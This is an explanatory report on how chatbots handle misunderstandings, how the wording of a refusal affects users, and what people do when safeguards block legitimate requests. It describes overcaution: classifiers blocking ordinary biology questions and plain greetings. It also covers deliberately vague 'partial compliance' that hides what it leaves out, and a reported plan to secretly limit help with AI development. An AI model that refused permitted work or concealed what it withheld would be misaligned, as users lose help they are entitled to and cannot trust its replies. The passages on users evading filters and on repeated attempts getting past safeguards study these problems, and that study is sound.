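There is some evidence that offering options, the response participants preferred, also works, because the most similar strategy, listing what the caller can say, helped. The evidence on repeating the question is more mixed. Participants in the scripted study ranked it low, but it resolved almost half of RoomLine's non-understandings.

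After a non-understanding, callers rephrased about 45 percent of the time and repeated themselves about 20 percent of the time. Rephrasing was the most common response, but it did not work measurably better than repeating. Recovery was highest, at 63 percent, when callers said something with a different meaning, often because RoomLine had moved on to another question.

For a second group, a human operator who could hear the calls chose RoomLine's response. Repeating worked significantly better than rephrasing in this group, probably because the operator asked for a repeat only when it was likely to help, such as after a noise on the line. Bohus and Rudnicky note that an earlier study found the opposite and warn that such results may not apply to other systems. Repeating is less likely to help in a text chatbot, because the same classifier normally gives the same words the same score.

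Braggaar and colleagues cite a similar result for text conversations, where the repairs customers used most were not necessarily the most effective. In those simulated conversations about health appointments, customers often rephrased, but the chatbot recognised their goal more often when they stated it again.

*System and User Strategies to Repair Conversational Breakdowns of Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Alghamdi, Halvey and Nicol, 2024) reviews 36 studies of voice systems. When a system misunderstood them, users most often repeated or reworded what they had said. They also added details, removed them, corrected a specific mistake, or spoke more slowly and clearly. One of the studies found that careful pronunciation often made recognition worse.

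Myers, Furqan and colleagues, in *Patterns for How Users Overcome Obstacles in Voice User Interfaces*, observed 12 people using a voice-controlled calendar over three sessions. Participants tended to guess what would work instead of relying on the visual aids or remembering what had worked before. Language errors were the most frequent obstacle, but other obstacles were more likely to frustrate or confuse people. RoomLine's callers similarly said "Help" in only 7 of 226 sessions, although the researchers had told them they could say it at any time. Help that appears after a breakdown may therefore reach more people than help they have to request.

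Failed turns also lower the chance that a caller finishes the task. Bohus and Rudnicky fitted this formula to RoomLine's calls:

P(success) = σ( 5.28 − 7.41n − 16.62m )

Here *n* is the share of turns with a non-understanding, *m* is the share with a misunderstanding, and σ turns the result into a probability. The formula predicts success in 96 percent of calls if 30 percent of turns are non-understandings and none are misunderstandings, and in 57 percent if those shares are swapped. The coefficient for misunderstandings is 2.24 times as large as the one for non-understandings, perhaps because the system carries on with a wrong fact until the caller notices and corrects it.

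### Twenty weeks of medication reminders

People may put up with frequent breakdowns if a system is useful enough. In *It feels like hard work trying to talk to it*, Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025) studied seven older adults with mild cognitive impairment, each paired with a family caregiver. For 20 weeks, a Google Home speaker in each home asked at set times whether the older adult had taken their medication.

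Mathur and colleagues found breakdowns in 324 of 844 interactions, or 38 percent. They counted any reply that failed to fit the user's expectations or goals, including cases where the speaker recognised every word. Some breakdowns belong to more than one category:

| Type of breakdown | Share of the 324 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 68% | It cannot tell a caregiver whether a pill was taken that morning |
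| Explanation | 43% | It cannot explain why it is asking about medication again |
| Language | 39% | It tells the user to try again but does not explain how |
| Flow | 21% | It offers a reminder while the user is going to check with someone |

Participants simplified their language, repeated themselves, reminded the speaker of earlier conversations and asked other people in the house for help. Many of these attempts failed because the software followed a rigid script. Rewording a question about yesterday's pills could not help either, because the system had no record of them. One caregiver still thought they only needed to learn "the right words and timings".

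After the first four weeks, participants gave the system an average usability score of 85 out of 100. They valued the reminders despite the breakdowns, so a high rating is weak evidence that a system handles failure well. The study is small, and the speaker ran an older scripted assistant, so the 38 percent figure is not an estimate for current language models.

It can also be safer for a chatbot to say it can't help than to guess. If a caregiver asks a smart speaker whether someone has taken a blood pressure pill and it replies that it can't help, the caregiver can check the pillbox. A mistaken "no" could lead the caregiver to give a second dose.

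### When a misunderstanding becomes a safety failure

*Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which participants put medical problems to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in their own words. They then described what they would do based on the answers, but did not actually do it. A doctor and a pharmacist rated the worst harm each action could cause.

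Participants reached a decision in 168 of the study's 394 tasks. In 49 of those, or 29 percent, the action could have caused harm, and in 27 it could have caused death. One was the exchange described earlier, in which Siri responded to a question about alcohol and an opioid painkiller by setting an alarm.

The assistants differed mainly in how often they gave people something to act on. The last column below is calculated from the published counts:

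| Assistant | Tasks that ended without a decision | Potentially harmful decisions, share of all tasks | Potentially harmful decisions, share of decisions made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 92% | 1% | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Google Assistant | 56% | 16% | 20 of 57 (35%) |
| Siri | 22% | 21% | 27 of 100 (27%) |

Siri was linked to the most potential harm overall, but a decision made with Siri was no more likely to be harmful than one made with Google Assistant. Siri usually showed web pages, so more people found something to act on. Alexa rarely gave a usable answer, which frustrated participants but kept the number of dangerous decisions low.

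Participants preferred Siri, even though it had the most potentially harmful outcomes. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median trust rating was 6 for Siri, 4 for Google Assistant and 1 for Alexa. Participants liked Siri's links and the transcript it displayed of their speech. The transcript could reveal a speech recognition error, but not whether the advice fitted the problem.

Users' attempts to correct a misunderstanding sometimes caused the danger. One participant had to help an elderly man who had grabbed his chest and fallen. Siri garbled the first description and searched the web for the garbled text. The participant then asked what to do "if a guy falls down", found advice about falls and planned to keep the man still. The second question was easier to recognise, but it left out that the man had grabbed his chest, which was the strongest sign of a heart problem.

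Another participant needed to know whether ginseng was safe with Coumadin, a blood thinner. The participant asked Alexa to define each word and got reasonable definitions, but neither covered the interaction between the two substances. After a third query got no answer, the participant decided that the combination was safe.

Bickmore and colleagues analysed 44 of the harmful cases in detail. They attributed 13 to the assistant, 20 to the user and 11 to both. In 24 cases, the participant's first question was complete and correct, so clearer wording at the start would not have been enough to prevent the harm.

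The researchers deliberately wrote problems beyond the assistants' abilities, rated the worst possible outcome, and used assistants from 2017 and 2018, so the percentages do not describe everyday use. The cases are still good evidence of how a misunderstanding can lead to harm.

### What changes with language models

A language model can handle many messages that the older systems could not. It would probably recognise "erase reservation", understand a misspelled word and find the question in a long message. It would also still have access to the earlier mention of the man's chest pain when the user asked a shorter question.

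Other messages may fail less obviously. In the insurance study, a brief message without context led to an error notice, whereas a language model can guess what the user meant and answer. It may also answer a very specific question confidently without having the information it needs. This is the shift towards misunderstandings described earlier, and misunderstandings did more damage in RoomLine. It resembles the "top response" in Ashktorab and colleagues' study, where the chatbot acts on its best guess and leaves the user to find the mistake.

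A fluent answer also makes the mistake harder to notice. People may not realize that a well-written paragraph is about the wrong medicine, whereas an alarm set in reply to a medical question looks odd. *SAFETYKIT* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "impostor effect" for harm that can arise when a chatbot gives a false impression of its nature or abilities, and includes the Siri case. It cites earlier research in which people believed information more when it came from chatbots that seemed more human.

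A user who notices the misunderstanding can correct the model in the next message, edit the original message if the app allows it, or start a new conversation. After a correction, the wrong interpretation stays in the text the model reads on each turn and may continue to influence its answers. Editing or starting again removes it, but a new conversation also loses any details the user forgets to repeat, such as an allergy, which can recreate the problem in the chest pain case.

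### When a model should ask

A model can ask a *clarifying question* instead of guessing, which starts a repair before the user sees a wrong answer. If someone writes "How much can I take?" after mentioning two medicines, the model can ask which one they mean.

Asking costs the user time, so it isn't always worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that the model's best interpretation is right, *M* the cost of a wrong answer and *Q* the cost of a question. An immediate answer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × M. If the user's reply would settle the matter, the model should ask when:

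(1 − p) × M > Q, or equivalently p < 1 − Q/M

The more harm a wrong answer would do, the surer a model should be before it answers without asking a clarifying question. Suppose a wrong answer about a recipe is five times as bad as the inconvenience of a clarifying question. The model should then ask only if it is less than 80 percent sure. If a wrong answer about a dose of medicine is 200 times as bad, it should ask unless it is at least 99.5 percent sure.

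Questions are less useful if people ignore them or give unclear replies. If only half of the replies settled the matter, the threshold for the recipe would fall from 80 to 60 percent. Too many questions also irritate people. Participants in the scripted study found confirmations polite, but some disliked the extra turn and thought repeated checking made the chatbot seem less competent.

The rule depends on the model's estimate of *p*, so it doesn't solve the problem of detecting misunderstandings. If the model assigns 99.9 percent probability to a wrong interpretation, it won't ask for clarification, however serious the mistake would be. Developers could reduce this problem by requiring the model to ask certain questions about high-risk subjects, such as which other medicines the user takes, even when the request seems clear.

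The medical cases give a rough idea of how much clarifying questions could help. In 21 of the 44 harmful cases, the participant left out relevant information at the start, dropped it after a failure or split the problem into partial questions. A good clarifying question might have recovered the missing facts. In 8 of those 21, the participant had dropped the information after a failure or spread it over several queries, so a model that tracked the conversation might not have needed to ask. The other 23 cases mostly involved wrong or incomplete answers, or correct answers that the participant misinterpreted, and clarifying questions would probably not have prevented those.

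Preference training can discourage chatbots from asking clarifying questions, because raters may prefer a complete answer even when a question would lead to a better one a turn later. Developers could avoid this by judging whether the whole conversation met the user's need. They would also have to count unnecessary questions, since a model that always asked could score well on accuracy and still be tiresome to use.

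To make a question easier to answer, a model could write three likely interpretations of the user's message, and the app could show them as buttons, along with "none of these" and a box for free text. This would give people the options they preferred, fitted to their message. The choices would still need testing, because a hurried user might pick a wrong interpretation if the right one isn't listed.

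When a mistake would do little damage, the model can state its interpretation and answer in the same message, for example "Assuming you mean the 200-gram tin, use half." The user can then correct the assumption without first having to answer a clarifying question. This is riskier with a dose of medicine, because someone may read the number, skip the assumption and take the wrong amount. The model should therefore ask what the user means before it gives any dose.

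## Does the wording of a refusal change how people take it?

People rate a refusal very differently depending on how the chatbot phrases it. Linguists who study refusals between people would expect this. Li and colleagues build on the idea of *face*, the self-image that a person presents to others. A refusal threatens face because it blocks what the person wanted and may imply that it was wrong to ask, so people tend to soften it with an apology, an explanation or another offer.

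Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles of denial in two studies, one on requests beyond a model's technical abilities and one on requests that its policies restrict. Participants found the plainest style, a brief refusal without a reason, more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the others. They generally liked a "diverting" style.

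### An experiment with five kinds of reply

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger experiment with 480 people in the United States. They used 20 questions, such as how to make a fire without matches, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each in advance:

- A *direct refusal* declines and gives no reason.
- An *explained refusal* declines and gives a reason.
- A *redirection* declines but offers related, safer information.
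- *Partial compliance* gives general information, leaves out the specifics and never mentions that it has done so.
- *Full compliance* answers the question completely.

Each question came with a motive for the participant to adopt. For the fire question, the participant played either a camper learning survival skills or someone planning a crime who might need to burn the evidence. Zheng and colleagues kept a question only if at least five of six annotators agreed on which motive was harmless and which was malicious.

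Participants used four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. They asked each chatbot two questions, one in a role with a harmless motive and one in a role with a malicious motive. One group got full answers in the harmless role and refusals in the malicious role, and the other group got the reverse. Each participant saw four full answers and one of each of the four other reply types, so the 3,840 ratings include 1,920 of full answers and 480 of each other type.

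These are the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, calculated from the published regression coefficients:

| Reply | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Frustration | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.38 | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.96 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.96 | 3.41 | 4.41 | 5.34 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 4.25 | 4.51 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 2.59 | 4.57 | 3.58 | 4.25 |
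| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 1.70 | 5.15 | 2.72 | 3.60 |

Zheng and colleagues report that partial compliance reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with direct refusal. That figure compares increases over a full answer. Direct refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points and partial compliance raised it by 1.11, which is 61 percent less. The frustration rating itself was about a third lower with partial compliance (3.41) than with direct refusal (5.15).

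Unexplained refusals ranked last in both studies. The findings on redirection are less consistent. In Zheng and colleagues' study, it did no better than an explanation on most measures and clearly worse on transparency.

### How much the user's motive mattered

The assigned motive explained almost none of the variation in satisfaction, frustration or transparency. The best predictor was how well participants thought the reply matched their expectations about what the chatbot should share. But participants rated this match and their satisfaction in the same short survey, so the two ratings may partly measure the same reaction.

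In a further analysis, Zheng and colleagues conclude that people react worse to refusals in the malicious role than in the harmless one. The coefficients don't support this. The analysis includes the motive, the type of reply and whether the reply suited the motive. In this experiment, the last of these follows automatically from the other two, because a refusal always suited the malicious role and never suited the harmless one. The analysis therefore can't separate their effects, and only the totals for each combination mean anything. Here are those totals for satisfaction, as differences from a full answer in the harmless role:

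| Reply | Harmless motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 0 | −0.33 |
| Partial compliance | −1.56 | −1.58 |
| Redirection | −3.01 | −2.80 |
| Explained refusal | −3.16 | −2.54 |
| Direct refusal | −3.94 | −3.28 |

People in the harmless role were slightly less satisfied with the three open refusals than people in the malicious role were. That makes sense, because someone with a legitimate question has more reason to feel wronged. These differences were much smaller than the differences between the replies, so the main finding about motive still holds.

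This finding holds at least for people playing a role. Zheng and colleagues could not check whether participants stayed in role, and someone who really wanted to burn evidence might react differently from a volunteer who had just read a sentence about it.

### Why satisfaction does not measure safety

Participants were more satisfied with a full answer than with any kind of refusal, even when playing a malicious user. A developer who trained a model purely on satisfaction would therefore teach it to comply with everyone.

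Asking people about ethics instead doesn't solve the problem, because participants in the malicious role rated full compliance about 1.7 points higher for ethical appropriateness than a direct refusal. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's behaviour shapes what people think it should do.

A simpler explanation is that the questions seemed safe to answer. They included "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", and the researchers had screened every reply for harmful content. In the malicious version of the vaccine question, the person asking was writing a speech against vaccination. An accurate account of how vaccines work would have helped them little, so a participant could reasonably think it was silly to refuse.

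The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people take a refusal of an ordinary question, which is the usual situation in a false positive, but much weaker evidence about how they take a refusal to give dangerous instructions. Zheng and colleagues argue that developers should focus less on detecting intent and more on writing better refusals. But a well-worded reply still has to withhold the right information, and people's ratings can't show whether it did.

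### A refusal that the user may not notice

People may like partial compliance partly because it hides the refusal. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". They instructed GPT-4o not to make any explicit statement about limits.

Suppose a camper asks a chatbot how to make a fire, and it replies that most methods rely on friction, dry material and patience. The camper may conclude that the chatbot knows nothing more, or that there is nothing more to know. If the chatbot had openly refused, the camper would at least know to look in a survival manual.

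Participants noticed that partial compliance left something out. They rated it 1.34 points below a full answer for how far the chatbot had complied, compared with 4.18 points below for a direct refusal. They also rated partial compliance slightly higher for transparency than an explained refusal (4.41 against 4.25), even though only the explained refusal told them that the chatbot was withholding an answer and why. Users can only judge transparency from what they see, so their ratings are a poor test of whether a reply hides something.

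A safe completion can give the same general information and still be open about the limit, as GPT-5's reply about fireworks was. The experiment included no such reply, so we can't tell how much of partial compliance's advantage came from the useful information and how much from not saying "no". A future experiment could settle this by adding a sentence to each partial answer saying what the answer leaves out.

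Each exchange also ended after a single reply. In a real conversation, the camper could ask which wood to use and get another vague answer. After two or three vague answers, the chatbot might seem evasive or incompetent, and a plain refusal might have been less irritating. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which focuses on mental health support, argues for studying refusals as experiences that develop over a conversation. The participants' location also matters, since norms about how to say no vary between cultures.

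### What models write and what their training rewards

Zheng and colleagues also looked at whether models use the style that people preferred. They sent nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, 485 questions, each in three versions: with no motive, with a harmless one and with a malicious one. The models changed their replies when the question included a motive. With the milder questions, they often answered the harmless version and refused the malicious one.

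Partial compliance was less common than the other kinds of refusal, and rarest when the motive was malicious. The GPT-4 models used direct refusals the most, while Claude tended to redirect. All nine models predate GPT-5 and its safe-completion training, so the pattern may have changed.

The researchers then had five reward models used in preference training, and GPT-4o as a judge, score the five types of reply. Partial compliance often came last among the refusals, whatever the user's motive. Several of the six models ranked direct refusals first when the motive was malicious, but the rankings varied. On questions that sounded harmful, two models gave full compliance the top score even with a malicious motive.

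Zheng and colleagues treat reward models' low scores for partial compliance as a flaw, because training with these models would steer a chatbot away from what users like. But the scores could be partly right. A vague answer that hides its gaps is bad in most conversations, and developers may have wanted their reward models to penalise vagueness. A better target for training would be an answer that is specific about the safe part of a request and open about what it leaves out.

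Newer models refuse differently from older ones. Li and colleagues first record whether a model complied. If it didn't, they classify the reason it gave, and then the wording that softened or sharpened the refusal. The reason matters because it assigns responsibility. "I don't have access to that" attributes the refusal to the model's limits, "my guidelines don't allow it" to the company's rules, and "that would be wrong" to a fault in the request.

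Most of the collected refusals gave an ethical reason, while only 6 percent cited rules and 1 percent cited a lack of ability. Nine in ten were explicit, and none contained a hedge such as "I'm not sure I can". Apologies appeared in more than 90 percent of refusals from the OpenAI and Anthropic models of early 2024, but in 4 percent or less of refusals from those of early 2026.

In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) analysed the language chatbots use to refuse unsafe requests. The refusals tended to open with an apology and then moralise, advising users about what is "important" and "not appropriate". Together with Li and colleagues' results, this suggests that newer models still moralise but no longer apologise.

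Li and colleagues worry that refusals presenting a request as wrong could shame people or provoke them into arguing. About 40 percent of the refusals they collected on suicide and self-harm did this, although clinical guidance calls for a non-judgemental attitude. But they studied only the models' replies, not users' reactions. Zheng and colleagues found that people prefer refusals that give a reason, and their example of one mentions the risk of enabling harm. Neither study compares a moral reason with a neutral one, so the harm from moralising remains a plausible guess.

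### Replies to abusive users

When a user insults or harasses a chatbot, the developer may want a reply that bystanders find appropriate, or one that stops the abuse, rather than one that satisfies the user. Different replies did best in studies that measured these outcomes.

Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, asked 472 people how acceptable chatbots' replies to abuse would be in a workplace. Polite refusals, such as "That is not something I feel compelled to answer", scored highest overall, while flirting and insulting the user back scored lowest. To collect the replies, they sent 109 typical abusive messages to commercial assistants, older rule-based chatbots and models trained on conversations. They based these messages on the abuse, mostly sexual, that they found in about 5 percent of 600,000 customer conversations.

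The best reply also depended on the type of message. These are average scores between 0 and 1:

| Reply | Questions about gender or sexuality | Sexual comments | Sexual insults | Sexual demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.478 | 0.493 | 0.491 | 0.465 |
| Avoiding a direct answer | 0.376 | 0.414 | 0.417 | 0.483 |
| Telling the user off | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.453 | 0.434 |
| Joke | 0.440 | 0.396 | – | 0.432 |

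Raters judged evasive replies among the worst responses to questions about gender or sexuality but the best response to sexual demands. Ratings also varied by age, with jokes ranking second among raters aged 25 to 34 and last among those aged 45 or over, though only 190 raters provided usable demographic data.

These raters judged other people's conversations, but Cercas Curry and Rieser argue that the real test is how the abusive users themselves respond. They describe a partial test from 2019, in which Chin and Yi compared avoidance, empathy and counterattack and recorded users' emotional reactions, hoping that feelings such as guilt would eventually stop the abuse. But the participants had been told to abuse the system, so they had little reason to feel guilty.

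Paranjape and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, tested replies on people who had chosen to be offensive. Their social chatbot compared each message with a list of offensive phrases and, when it found one, sent a reply that followed one of several strategies. The researchers then measured how often the user said something else offensive in the same conversation:

| Reply | Without the user's name | With the user's name |
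|---|---|---|
| Ask why the user said it | 52.0% | 63.8% |
| Politely avoid the subject | 55.4% | 39.1% |
| Avoid it and propose a new topic | 58.3% | 34.6% |
| Show empathy and propose a new topic | 46.1% | – |
| Confront the user and propose a new topic | 56.7% | – |

Including the user's name made avoidance much more effective but made asking why less effective. Paranjape and colleagues suggest that users who are addressed by name and asked to explain an insult feel pushed to defend it, which prolongs the argument. The best reply, at 34.6 percent, did better than the empathetic one by more than the margins of error.

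By this measure, a reply that drives people away would look successful, because a user who leaves at once can't offend again in that conversation. Dinan and colleagues also warn that a strategy can reduce repeat offences and still fall short in other ways. A chatbot that changes the subject, for instance, doesn't tell the user that the insult was unacceptable.

A related problem arises when an abusive user gives a current model a legitimate task. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, gave eight models harmless tasks, such as fixing code, in English and Chinese. Over five turns, the user became frustrated, then insulting, then persistently abusive. They examined the last reply in 48 such conversations for each model.

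Gemini 3.1 Pro ended the exchange without offering a way back in 24 of its 48 replies, often with a short line such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here". GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 15, and Claude Fable 5 never did. Claude Fable 5 said it was still available in every reply, but it did visible work on a task in only 7 of 48, compared with 38 for GPT-5.5 and 44 for Grok 4.5.

Fable 5's replies would probably seem more welcoming than Gemini's, but most of them got the user no further with the code. A study that looked only at wording would miss this, just as the transparency ratings did not capture what partially compliant replies left out. Guey and colleagues did not test how users reacted, so it's unclear whether the offer to resume calms people or annoys them further.

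### What fixed text can achieve

A canned response can say more than "I can't help with that". In Cercas Curry and Rieser's study, the best-rated system was Alley, a rule-based chatbot for language learners, which politely refused 31 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for Amazon's Alexa. A model trained on Reddit conversations without abusive words scored far lower than either, and 44 percent of its replies could be read as flirting. Carefully written fixed replies did better than the learned models of 2018, but that result is weak evidence about current models.

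The wrapper can also select from several fixed texts. It could use a polite refusal for an insult and an evasive reply for a sexual demand, or insert the user's name as Paranjape and colleagues did. For an unsafe request, the stated reason could depend on the classifier's category, so that a block for suspected hacking reads differently from one for biology. A fixed text can be worded to attribute the limit to the company's rules and acknowledge that the check may be wrong, which avoids accusing a legitimate user.

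Zheng and colleagues' ratings give a rough idea of how far a reason alone can go. The table below shows how much of the improvement from direct refusal to partial compliance an explained refusal achieved:

| Measure | Share of the improvement achieved by giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 91% |
| Ethical appropriateness | 52% |
| Frustration | 31% |
| Helpfulness | 27% |

A good explanation achieves most of the available gain in transparency but only about a quarter of the gain in helpfulness. A canned response would probably achieve less of both, because GPT-4o wrote a separate explanation for each question, whereas a canned reason can only describe a category.

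The rest of the improvement requires a reply that responds to what the user wrote. Paranjape and colleagues thought their own fallback line, "Sorry, I'm not sure how to answer that", made users feel ignored. They had a small language model acknowledge the user's message instead, and another part of the system then changed the subject. This could work well, but generating the acknowledgement was usually the slowest step in the turn.

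The question about cleaning products shows a limit of fixed text. A canned response to a suspected request for toxic gas could include first-aid advice that suits nearly everyone who triggered the block, but it couldn't tell someone using bleach which of their other products not to mix with it. For that, the wrapper has to let a model answer, either the original or a fallback.

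## What do people do when a safeguard blocks a legitimate request?

Some people reword the request, as they would after a misunderstanding. Others switch to another model, appeal, complain in public or leave. A *workaround* is any step a user takes to reach a goal after a fallback or refusal. Many people needed one in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost every question about biology.

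### Why Anthropic blocked most of biology

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough. It was worried about well-funded groups using the model for dangerous research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models of Fable 5's class predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The virus in the test is used to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

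The text of a request often doesn't show how the person plans to use the answer. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A question about those components could come from someone making a medicine or a poison.

Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. It instead released the model with a wide safety margin and sent most biology and chemistry questions to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

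### What users complained about

The day after the launch, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched models. The same question got a normal answer later that week (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, quoted by Reece (2026), objected that the filters often blocked even medical questions. Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

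*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. He described a switch at the start of nearly every Claude Code session, including one in which the only typed message was "hello!". Anthropic's classifiers also read background text such as saved memories, which might explain the switch. But Famulare noted that the tool had not read any files, and the cause is unclear.

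Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average is a poor guide to a biologist's experience, because the blocks fall mostly on people who work in the blocked fields. Someone like Famulare could see a switch in nearly every session even with an overall rate that low.

Blocking the simplest questions probably did the least damage, though they made the most striking examples. Opus 4.8 can explain what a protein is about as well as Fable 5 can. Someone designing a drug loses much more, because the stronger model would have made a difference to that work.

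### What changed in August

In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85 percent fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests. It told users to expect far fewer of them on questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework, and promised healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

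The 85 percent figure measures the drop in all fallbacks, whether or not they were mistaken. Suppose 100 fallbacks before the update consisted of 90 harmless requests and 10 dual-use ones. If the new classifier still caught all 10 dual-use requests, only 5 of the 15 remaining fallbacks would be harmless requests, and the harmless share would fall from 90 percent to a third. A classifier could also reach 85 percent partly by missing some dual-use requests. Anthropic checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use material but did not give a miss rate in its announcement.

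Later test results suggest that the safeguards only slightly reduce performance across science as a whole. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares Mythos 5.2, which is available only to vetted organisations, with Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3 percent and Fable 74.6 percent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. Anthropic published a protein design score for Mythos but none for Fable, so the loss in that field could be much larger than the average.

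### The workarounds

Both companies suggest changing the request. OpenAI advises users to narrow it and include only the context needed to explain the outcome they want. For biology, this means focusing on safety, prevention or analysis and leaving out unnecessary procedural details. OpenAI also warns that rewording a forbidden request doesn't make it acceptable.

Editing a blocked message can work better than adding a clarification below it, because a clarification leaves the blocked message in the conversation. Anthropic tells people who switch back to Fable 5 that editing the previous message "often helps".

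Switching to another model takes the least effort, since Anthropic's apps do it automatically and OpenAI offered a button for it in Codex. People whose sessions keep switching can also select the weaker model from the start. This avoids the interruptions, but they give up the stronger model even for requests that no classifier would block.

People can also split off the sensitive part of a request and handle it themselves. A pharmacologist could ask Fable 5 to tidy a spreadsheet, then look up the toxic doses herself in a reference book. This only works if the parts are separable, because a spreadsheet that lists toxins can itself trigger the classifier.

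Appeals are slower and of little use to someone who needs an answer within the hour. OpenAI asks people whose harmless requests are repeatedly blocked to send its support team the exact notice, the model, the time, the request ID if available, and a short description of the task. Anthropic has a feedback button and says reports of wrongful blocks help it narrow the safeguards.

Public complaints can bring quick changes. Anthropic dropped its plan to secretly limit Fable 5's help with AI development about a day after the launch, but the main biology update took two months. The two changes are hard to compare because announcing a switch is mostly a policy decision, while a more precise classifier needs new training data and testing. The complaints also differed. Fortune (2026) reported that the backlash centred on the hidden limits, while the biology restrictions openly redirected users to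 another model.

Most of this evidence comes from help pages, news reports and bug reports. It shows which workarounds are available, but not how many people use them or how often they work.

### Filters in a companion app

There is more evidence about users' reactions on Character.AI, a platform where people create characters and chat with them. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,078 posts from Reddit communities for the platform's users and 2,468 character descriptions written by users. Of the most popular characters, 63 percent had descriptions that set up an intimate relationship with the user.

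Over the past few years, Character.AI has restricted what its characters may say. In the Reddit posts, users complained far more often about too little sexual content than about too much. One user wrote that the filter now stopped even cuddling and kissing. Others found it inconsistent, because characters could still make degrading remarks about people's gender or disabilities.

The filter could also cut off a reply midway, often at the climax of a scene. When a biology question is blocked, a fallback model can supply most of what the user wanted. It helps less with a story, because the interruption spoils the scene even if the next reply is fine, and another model might not keep the character's voice.

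Some users asked the community how to get past the filters. Others shared techniques and results, which drew praise. One person who thought the characters had become dull said they got bored after a few messages and switched to social media. Many users blamed the filters for making characters less creative, but the posts can't show whether the filters or some other change to the model caused this.

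It's also harder to say which of these requests were legitimate. The platform had many users under 18 before it announced a ban on them in October 2025, and a filter that stops sexual roleplay with a 14-year-old is working correctly. Adults may have had good reason to object to the same filter. Other users were upset when characters became sexual unprompted, so a looser filter for everyone would have made their experience worse. Kieserman and colleagues suggest letting users hide intimate characters, or labelling characters with tags and warnings. Either approach would depend less on a single setting for everyone.

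The researchers also warn that heavy restrictions may push users towards less regulated platforms. This is plausible, since several competitors offer similar characters, but the study didn't follow anyone who left. People who post on Reddit may also be more frustrated, or more interested in getting round filters, than other users.

### When repair looks like evasion

People normally reword a message that has been misunderstood. But sending several close variants of a blocked message can resemble an attempt to find a version that gets past the safeguard. A nurse trying to clarify a request and an attacker trying to disguise one may both replace an alarming word with a milder one.

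Companies have reason to look for patterns across requests, because a single biology request can look legitimate and a check that examines one request at a time may miss the larger project. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic found researchers who had concealed their location and the purpose of their work. Anthropic keeps all traffic to models of Fable 5's class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives.

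A safeguard with no memory also gives an attacker unlimited attempts. Suppose that each new version of a harmful request has a 5 percent chance of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* versions succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives 5 percent for one attempt, 19 percent for four and 64 percent for 20.

According to OpenAI's guidance in June 2026, an account could trigger *account-level checks* if OpenAI's systems had recently flagged a high volume of its cybersecurity or biology requests as potentially risky. These checks could then apply temporarily to every request the account sent to the two more capable GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. OpenAI planned to apply the checks across ChatGPT and Codex, so activity in one could slow down requests in the other.

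The checks end once recent activity no longer meets OpenAI's criteria and the temporary period runs out, but new activity that looks risky can extend that period. Pressing the thumbs-down button on a response doesn't immediately remove the checks.

If a user follows OpenAI's advice to try again with a narrower request and the system flags the new version too, the retry may count towards the volume of flagged requests that triggers or prolongs the checks. OpenAI doesn't say how many flags it takes, or whether it counts several versions of one question separately, so users can't tell when another attempt is likely to make things worse.

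### A nurse's four messages

Suppose a nurse is looking after a patient who may have taken an evening dose of digoxin, a heart drug, twice. The nurse's app has no fallback model, so a block produces no answer. The nurse asks a question and then rewords it three times. A classifier blocks any message that scores 0.6 or more, and these are invented scores for each message on its own:

| Message | Score | Result |
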